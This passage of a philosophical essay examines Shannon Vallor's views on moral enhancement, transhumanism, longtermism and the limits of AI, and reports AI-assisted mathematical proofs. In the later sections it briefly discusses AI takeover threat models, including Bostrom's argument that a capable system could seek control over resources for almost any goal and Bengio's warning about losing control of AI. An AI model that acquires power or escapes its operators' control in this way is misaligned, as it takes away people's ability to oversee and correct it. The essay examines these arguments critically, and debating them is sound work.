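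Moral enhancement, as they use the term, means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice, so that people feel gratitude, anger, remorse and forgiveness when they should. Possible methods include genetic treatment, some antidepressants, and oxytocin, a hormone that one experiment linked with trust.

Persson and Savulescu share Vallor's belief that our power has outgrown our moral character, but draw nearly the opposite practical lesson from it. The philosopher John Harris disputes their starting point, citing the eradication of smallpox as evidence that great benefits are not obviously harder to produce than great harms. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton argues that research into moral enhancement would add to the same body of dangerous knowledge, but that if scientists stop, we lose the moral progress that was supposed to save us.

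Carter and Gordon have a more basic objection: nobody can pursue moral enhancement while forbidding cognitive enhancement. They argue that cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which involves more than knowing a lot of facts. They describe Derek, who memorises sports statistics until he can hardly follow a conversation or make everyday decisions. He knows more than most people, but his cognitive life has gone wrong because he lacks practical wisdom. Practical wisdom is also a moral good, since nobody can live well without knowing how to. Moral improvement has a cognitive side too. Gratitude, for example, involves judging that someone has done you a favour.

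This argument is convincing about the aims of enhancement but less so about particular drugs. A drug that only doubled people's memory might not count as a real enhancement in Carter and Gordon's sense. It would still be dangerous, because someone like Derek who was obsessed with viruses would be close to what Persson and Savulescu fear.

Willows's doubt that drugs can supply prudence applies here too. Parents who became more altruistic through treatment would still have to work out which traits to choose for an embryo. Persson and Savulescu could reply that they want to prevent catastrophe, and that this only requires people to be unwilling to kill millions. That seems right, but people who want to kill millions are unlikely to volunteer for treatment, so the programme would probably have to be compulsory, and whoever ran it would need a great deal of wisdom.

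Carter and Gordon propose dropping the labels "moral" and "cognitive" and examining each enhancement separately. They would ask how well it works, what else it does, whether it would lead people to treat one another better, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. They think cost-benefit analysis can handle these questions. It probably can for small enhancements, but Vallor's point about opacity is an objection to using it for radical ones.

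### The bootstrapping problem

The people running a compulsory programme would face a version of what Vallor calls the "bootstrapping problem", that we need wisdom to gain wisdom. Someone has to recognise which teachers, habits or drugs would make us wiser, and the people who most need help are the least able to choose it.

Taking good advice does not seem to solve this. Carter and Gordon imagine Matilda, who follows a newspaper columnist's long list of advice on living well without ever asking why any of it is true. They say she has practical wisdom but lacks deeper understanding. On Vallor's view she would also lack practical wisdom, because the list will not help her in a situation the columnist did not think of. Matilda also needed some judgment, or luck, to pick a good columnist.

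Vallor's answer is that moral practice and better technology improve each other in turn. People can start with the little wisdom they have and make a small improvement in their habits or tools, which makes the next improvement easier. For example, engineers who have learned to notice how often their app interrupts people can redesign it to interrupt less. Its users, some of whom are engineers, then find it easier to concentrate and reflect. People learn many skills this way. A beginner at the piano can't hear everything wrong with her playing, but she can hear the worst mistakes, and correcting them trains her ear.

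Vallor's reply to the philosopher Emily McRae also offers something to people who lack the imagination to invent a life. In it, she discusses Buddhist stories of extreme generosity, including one in which the Buddha, in an earlier life, gives away his wife and children. She thinks such stories break through narrow and self-serving ideas of what duty and love can be, so that readers gradually see more possibilities for action, though she does not want them to copy the Buddha. Good fiction about enhanced lives might have a similar effect without the risks of altering anyone's genome.

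The same process can also make people's judgment worse. Engineers whose pay depends on holding people's attention will build more distracting apps, and their distracted users will be less able to object. The piano student also hears a wrong note at once, whereas the effects of a heritable enhancement might take two generations to appear. The recursive answer therefore shows that learning is possible, not that it is likely, and it works best for the modest, reversible changes that worry Vallor least.

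It also assumes that the learner remains able to learn. Curzer, who proposes eight ways the virtues must change to suit our technology, thinks enhancement could threaten that ability. Habituation works partly because people feel ashamed when they behave badly. If parents edited shame out of their children, perhaps to spare them misery, later moral training might not repair the loss, because such training relies on shame.

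Vallor shares the concern, especially given the new interest in gene editing, but her 2017 reply offers more practical advice about rapid social change. She recommends habits of improvisation and experiment, and adds that the Confucians kept moral rituals from becoming rigid by treating them partly as an art. Such habits could help people whose circumstances keep changing, but not people who can no longer feel shame. Her position seems to require leaving capacities like shame alone until we understand them much better. It also gives her a reason to distrust the treatments that interest Persson and Savulescu, which would act directly on the moral emotions.

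### Who would have to learn?

Moral learners also need some agreement about what to learn. Huff admires Vallor's list of virtues but points out that she leaves most of their content open and admits people have never been less certain what honesty looks like. People usually learn such things from exemplars. Huff argues that this requires a community whose members trust one another and agree on whom to admire, and that such communities have become rarer. Movements that hoped to unite the world around shared moral principles, from the Muslim ummah to Marxism, have competed for centuries without resolution. He thinks a shared vocabulary of virtue is a more realistic aim.

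Vallor doesn't expect uniformity either. She suggests a model from *Star Trek*, the Federation, whose members share a set of civic virtues but otherwise keep their own cultures. The model is attractive for customs that stay local, but heritable enhancements would not stay local. If one country edits its children's genes and its neighbour does not, their citizens will still compete for jobs and marry one another, so each country will have a stake in the other's idea of a good life.

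Even a public that agreed about the virtues would meet opposition. Damien Williams objects in *Cultivating Technomoral Interrelations* that Vallor leaves out political and economic resistance. Some people make their money in ways that a more thoughtful public would threaten. To put her proposals into practice, he thinks, philosophers will need oversight authority, much more influence, and political mechanisms for changing what society values.

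Somebody profited from selling Ortega's rich man the player piano, and enhancement could be a much larger business. In *Reflexiones sobre las tecnologías de mejoramiento genético*, Diéguez (2014) observes that a medicine of improvement would have far more potential customers than one that only treats illness. He wants closer study of the motives and interests behind the wish for radical change, and considers it unfair to call everyone who proposes limits a bioconservative.

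Vallor concedes much of this in her reply to Don Howard, a philosopher who urged her to say more about civic virtues. She calls him "absolutely correct" that it is not enough for individuals to become wise consumers who flourish in their local communities. Finance, transport, research and food production now operate across continents, and preserving or improving them takes virtues that whole communities exercise together. She admits that she only sketches these virtues in her book, and she is unsure how far the idea of collective virtue can be extended. A government agency might act courageously for years, but in most virtue traditions character also requires the right feelings and motives, and it is unclear whether an agency can have any.

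This puzzle may matter less for enhancement than it seems to. A drug regulator doesn't have to feel humble to demand thirty years of follow-up before approving a heritable change, or to withdraw approval when the results are bad. Such rules could protect people from some of their worst wishes, though they wouldn't help anyone work out what to wish for. People with good judgment would still have to write the rules and defend them against companies that wanted them weakened, so individual character is still necessary, even if Howard is right that it isn't enough.

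## How does the argument carry over to AI and posthuman futures?

Bostrom hoped that AI would help people become wise enough to choose well among enhancements. Vallor's *The AI Mirror* (2024) gives reasons to doubt this. She thinks today's AI cannot supply the practical wisdom we lack, and that relying on it for our decisions could leave us with less. In *Review of The AI Mirror*, the philosopher Daniel Story (2024) calls the book a natural extension of *Technology and the Virtues*. He says it only implicitly criticises Ray Kurzweil, who expects humans to merge with AI. Vallor has criticised transhumanism and the idea of machine successors more directly in interviews.

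### Ortega and the mirror

Vallor again starts from autofabrication. Ortega held that a plan of life has to come before the technology that serves it, and Vallor applies this view to AI. A review in the magazine Comment quotes her as saying that we urgently need a "vital pretechnical program for AI" and haven't yet written one. For example, a hospital might buy software that drafts letters to patients so that its nurses can spend longer at the bedside or so that it can employ fewer of them, and better software won't settle which aim the hospital should have.

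She argues that AI can't write this program for us because it works like a mirror. In an interview with New Humanist (2024), she compared a language model's algorithm to the surface of a mirror and its training data to the light that falls on it. The output reflects patterns in what people have already written. As evidence, she cited how models handled a simpler version of a well-known puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. When researchers asked how to take only a goat across, even the latest models produced answers with several pointless trips, because they were copying the pattern of the harder puzzle.

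If AI reflects the past, letting it plan our future will keep us on our present course, which Vallor considers unsustainable. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *The AI Mirror* quotes her comparing this to climbing an unfamiliar mountain while looking in a mirror that points backwards. The comparison suits some systems very well. If a firm trains a model on twenty years of its own promotions, the model will tend to recommend the sort of people the firm already promotes. The comparison suits a chatbot less well, because past writing includes the views of abolitionists and other dissenters as well as those of the people they opposed. A user can ask for the dissenters' views but must then decide whether to act on them.

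The worry about repeating the past seems to conflict with Vallor's earlier worry that technology makes the future too strange to foresee, but both can be right if the conditions of life change quickly while people's aims stay the same. Within about a decade, social media changed how millions of people spend their evenings, but the companies behind it mostly sold advertising, as newspapers had done for centuries. Whether the future repeats the past or is too strange to foresee, people fail to choose their direction.

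Vallor's account of AI adds a danger that was less prominent in the argument from hubris. If machines take over moral and political reasoning, people will get less practice at it and may lose the skill, which she calls "moral deskilling". A magistrate who follows a program's sentencing recommendations for ten years may no longer be able to tell when one is unjust. This would make the bootstrapping problem worse, since people would be losing the wisdom they need to become wiser. The danger is plausible, but how much skill people lose probably depends on how they use the machines. A magistrate who wrote down her own sentence before looking at the recommendation might even improve.

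### What would a superhuman be?

In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, her May 2024 essay for Noema magazine, Vallor describes an exchange with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Both were speaking at a machine learning conference in September 2023, and Bengio had warned that people could lose control of "superhuman" AI within a few years. Vallor asked him how a system without conscious self-reflection, empathy or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver".

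By her account, Bengio interrupted to ask, "You don't think that your brain is a machine?" He then asked why a silicon machine could not perform the same computations as a brain. Vallor rejects the theory that the mind is a computer but calls it respectable. She was shocked instead that Bengio would not grant, at least at first, that human intelligence includes much more than current AI can do. Later in the session he returned to her question in a more conciliatory way, and she says she is still not sure what he really believes.

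Bengio's first question separates him from Vallor less than it might seem to, because in a passage that Comment quotes, she calls human beings biological machines, though "among those rare machines who make ourselves". His second question is a good one, because if brains produce intelligence by physical processes, anyone who thinks no machine could ever do the same has to explain why. But Vallor told Nautilus in late 2024 that she is not opposed in principle to the idea of machine minds and just doesn't think anyone is building them now.

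Vallor objects to the word "superhuman", which she takes to mean "human, but more so". We don't call an aeroplane or a cheetah superhuman for moving faster than any runner. On her account, Superman is superhuman because he loves, grieves, hopes and doubts as people do, only more intensely, and not because he can fly, which a rocket can do too. Bengio defines superhuman AI as a system that "outperforms humans on a vast array of tasks". Vallor replies that, by the standard of task performance, superhuman machines have existed since the Second World War, when the British computer Colossus broke codes faster than people could.

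This analysis of the word also bears on enhancement, although Vallor doesn't apply it that way in the essay. A person who could care for more people, and understand them better, would be closer to Superman than one who had given up sleep and grief to produce more. So her ideal of the superhuman seems to allow some radical enhancements but count against those that raise a person's output by removing other parts of a human life.

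As a point about usage, though, her claim is too strong. People call chess programs superhuman without concluding that the programs can fall in love. Bengio also has a reason to define the term by tasks, because he is warning about loss of control. A system that can outplan its operators could be dangerous whether or not it has feelings such as empathy. Vallor agrees that powerful and unpredictable AI needs much better governance, but she thinks Bengio could argue for it without the word "superhuman".

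Vallor makes a similar charge against definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Researchers once used the term for a machine equal to the human mind, and IBM still includes self-aware consciousness in its definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". She calls this change a "bait-and-switch" that removes everything without a market price from the idea of intelligence.

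To the claim that its definition itself shrinks the idea of the human, OpenAI could fairly reply that it was defining a kind of machine, not a kind of person. But Vallor also claims that the definition affects culture. She reports that when she tells audiences ChatGPT is only generating expected patterns of language, someone usually answers, "But so are we." This evidence is anecdotal and comes from people who attend lectures on AI, some of whom may have believed this long before OpenAI wrote its charter. It does show that some people hold the view she fears.

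### Machine successors and uploaded minds

Someone who thinks people are slow and unreliable machines may naturally want better machines to replace them. Vallor told Nautilus that some people take "a kind of religious comfort" in believing that they are bringing about "our machine successors". *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) calls them "AI successionists". They differ from people who foresee replacement without wishing for it, such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who has said humanity may be "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence".

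The idea resembles Ted Chu's "cosmic beings", and it faces Blackford's question of why anyone should adopt such a purpose. It is harder than radical enhancement to defend as an improvement for us. An enhanced person may survive to enjoy the result, whereas a successor machine could flourish without benefiting any human. Advocates of the idea would have to argue that the machines' lives would be valuable in themselves. Vallor thinks today's AI has no experiences, and if she is right, replacing people with such systems would leave nobody to enjoy anything. This objection would be weaker against machines that could feel.

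Her complaint about ends applies in either case. She told Nautilus that Silicon Valley treats efficiency as an end in itself, and that nobody would congratulate her on being the most efficient arsonist in the world. Likewise, if intelligence is understood as problem-solving power, a machine more intelligent than us isn't necessarily better than us, just as an enhancement is an improvement only relative to some end worth having. Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church's *The Future’s Not Written* (2025) quotes a passage from the book in which she describes "machine gods made in our diminished image", which would permanently fix values such as speed and optimisation in our institutions.

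Some transhumanists hope to upload their minds to machines. Vallor calls this a fantasy in *How the “mind-body problem” impacts the future of AI*, an excerpt from the book. Our minds depend on hormones, motor nerves and even gut bacteria as well as the brain, and she writes, "I am my body." This dependence is a good reason to doubt that copying the brain's wiring would copy the person. A transhumanist could propose simulating the rest of the body too, which would be much harder but isn't obviously impossible. The argument also has little force against brain implants, which leave the body in place.

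Asked in Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026) why transhumanism is becoming more popular, Vallor said that people are lonelier, busier and more uncertain than ever, and have lost faith in one another as institutions and local networks of care have broken down. She thinks contempt for humanity is a symptom of these conditions that people mistake for enlightenment. She also conceded that humanists have often been wrong to treat humans as exceptional, for example by denying that animals have feelings.

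Vallor's diagnosis may explain some of transhumanism's recent appeal, but it doesn't refute the movement. The Transhumanist Declaration dates from 1998, before social media. Bostrom's concern for the people who die every day is not contempt for humanity, and a person can love her neighbours while wanting them to live to 200.

### The quarrel with longtermism

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh very heavily in what we do now. Far more people may live in the future than are alive today, so longtermists often conclude that even a small reduction in the risk of human extinction is worth a great deal. Many of them consider AGI one of the main risks. According to Comment, Vallor finds this laughable and dangerous. She thinks today's AI is far too feeble to justify the fear, and that the longtermist calculation lets speculative threats outweigh the most urgent needs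 of people living now. Story adds that, in her view, steering large amounts of charitable money into AI research only consolidates power and worsens inequality.

She also traces fears of an AI takeover to colonial anxieties about domination. This may be true of some films, but it does little to answer Bostrom. He argues that control over resources is useful for almost any goal, so a capable system could seek it while pursuing something harmless, without wanting to dominate anyone.

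Vallor shares longtermists' concern for future generations but questions how much anyone can know about what would help them in the distant future, much as she earlier argued that utilitarians can't calculate the results of enhancement. Some longtermists have accepted much of this. In an interview with Robert Wiblin in February 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill argued that we know too little about the best possible future to aim directly at it, and that trying to lock in today's best guesses could make errors permanent. His view is close to technomoral humility, and it also gives longtermists a good reason to prevent extinction, which would leave no one to correct past mistakes.

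MacAskill also has a partial answer to the worry about power. He thinks it would be safer for a coalition of democracies to build superintelligence than for any single actor to do so. Vallor would probably ask why the coalition should build it at all.

Longtermism and transhumanism overlap, but they are separate views. The American Scholar's *The End Is Only the Beginning* quotes the longtermist Toby Ord, who thinks that reaching our full potential would probably transform us into "something beyond the humanity of today". Another longtermist could want humanity to survive for a million years without changing much. Vallor's argument from hubris applies much more directly to Ord's hope than to the wish to avoid extinction.

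### How have her claims about AI held up?

Some of these criticisms rely on claims about what AI can do, and several of those claims are now out of date. In the Nautilus interview, Vallor said that AI systems "just recirculate the same patterns and shapes with slight statistical variations". She also said that a model's explanation of its reasoning soon turns into nonsense if you question it further.

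In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof is 17 million lines long in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* reports that in October OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about the limits of approximate solutions to hard computing problems. Dana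 Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof contained a completely new construction.

These results are hard to describe as slight variations on old patterns. If "pattern" covers any new combination of existing ideas, then human mathematicians recirculate patterns too. Vallor had already granted part of the point. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, quotes her description of systems that "produce novel outputs" of the same general kind as their training data. The mirror comparison also leaves out feedback. A proof checker can show whether a new argument works, and no archive of old arguments contains that information.

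Her claim that AGI was "nowhere near" is harder to judge. If AGI means doing most economically valuable work better than people, the claim looked much weaker by late 2026 than it did in 2024. If it means a machine that experiences the world as we do, the proofs are irrelevant, because a correct proof is no evidence that its author felt anything. In a 2026 seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor went further and called general intelligence an incoherent concept that scientists should abandon, as they abandoned phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things. This is hard to reconcile with her earlier claim, since nothing can be near or far from an incoherent goal. But a government that doubts the concept may still need to prepare for machines that can do most office work.

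In 2025 she also told Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church that AI "isn't going to rise up and take over the world", and that a reflection of a mind doesn't think, just as a reflection of a flame doesn't burn. The comparison is misleading for a system that can write and run its own code, because such a system has effects whether or not it thinks. The comparison is therefore a poor reason to rule out an AI takeover, though this doesn't show that one will happen.

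### Who chooses the ends?

Vallor's claims about ends are much stronger. A computer can check a proof because mathematicians agree on what counts as one, but nobody has a similar way to check whether people should live for 300 years or whether a city should replace its teachers with tutoring software.

Vallor told Nautilus that she once tried to explain to a leader in AGI that justice has no mathematical solution, because people have conflicting values that don't fit on a single scale, and they have to negotiate. The leader replied, "I think that just means you're bad at math."

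If a future AI gave excellent advice about justice, Vallor's claim that AI cannot lead the way would need a different defence from the one based on mirrors. Ortega offers one. Even if a machine has better taste, a person who lets it choose her aims is like his rich man, who wants whatever other people want. She could take the machine's advice and still be making her own life, provided that she understood the reasons and could reject them. This argument would hold however capable AI became. But it shows only that we should choose our own aims, not that we would choose well, and some people might reasonably accept a little less self-making in return for fewer wars.

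The Comment reviewer thinks Vallor's account of our ends is confused. Vallor draws on Ortega's idea that humans make themselves, but also on Alasdair MacIntyre, who sees humans as animals that need the virtues because they depend on one another. The reviewer asks whether AI should help us make ourselves or help us become more virtuously dependent, which are "very different projects", and thinks Vallor may need a religious account of human beings to choose between them.

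The two ideas fit together better than this suggests. Ortega mainly meant making a life, which people learn to do from parents, teachers and friends. A man who gives up a career to look after his disabled brother is making himself someone his brother can depend on. The ideas conflict when a person's project is never to need anyone. MacIntyre's view gives a reason to object to that project and self-making alone does not, so Vallor has good reason to want both. Not every transhumanist has such a project. In *Postsecular Christian Transhumanism*, replying to a different article in Comment, Cannon (2026) calls it reductive to present the movement as a desire to escape dependence.

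The reviewer's complaint about vagueness is more damaging. Vallor says we should reject uses of AI that "unjustly and irresponsibly" diminish us, which hardly anyone would dispute. She is more specific in the Noema essay, where she wants AI used for environmental clean-up, infrastructure repair, climate analysis and tax forms. These are sensible uses, but people already agree about most of them. She offers less guidance on harder cases, such as a lonely widower who enjoys talking to a chatbot.

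Story thinks Vallor also neglects how mirrors can be useful. People have long used memoirs, rituals and histories to see themselves, and he quotes the memoirist Mary Karr, who says nobody can choose autonomously without understanding how the past influences them. AI might therefore help with autofabrication. A hospital that trained a model on its old records might discover that its doctors had been giving one group of patients too little pain relief. Vallor accepts uses like this and points out that artists have often painted Prudence as a woman looking into a mirror that shows what is behind her. The model would reveal the pattern, but the doctors would still have to recognise it as an injustice and change what they do.

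Story is also more confident than Vallor that people will stop mistaking the reflection for a mind. Arthur Conan Doyle believed in faked photographs of fairies, but people later learned what a photograph can and can't prove. This is somewhat reassuring, but photographs don't respond to people, and photography changed slowly enough for people to learn its limits. The limits of AI have changed so quickly that some of Vallor's own judgments about them proved wrong within two years.
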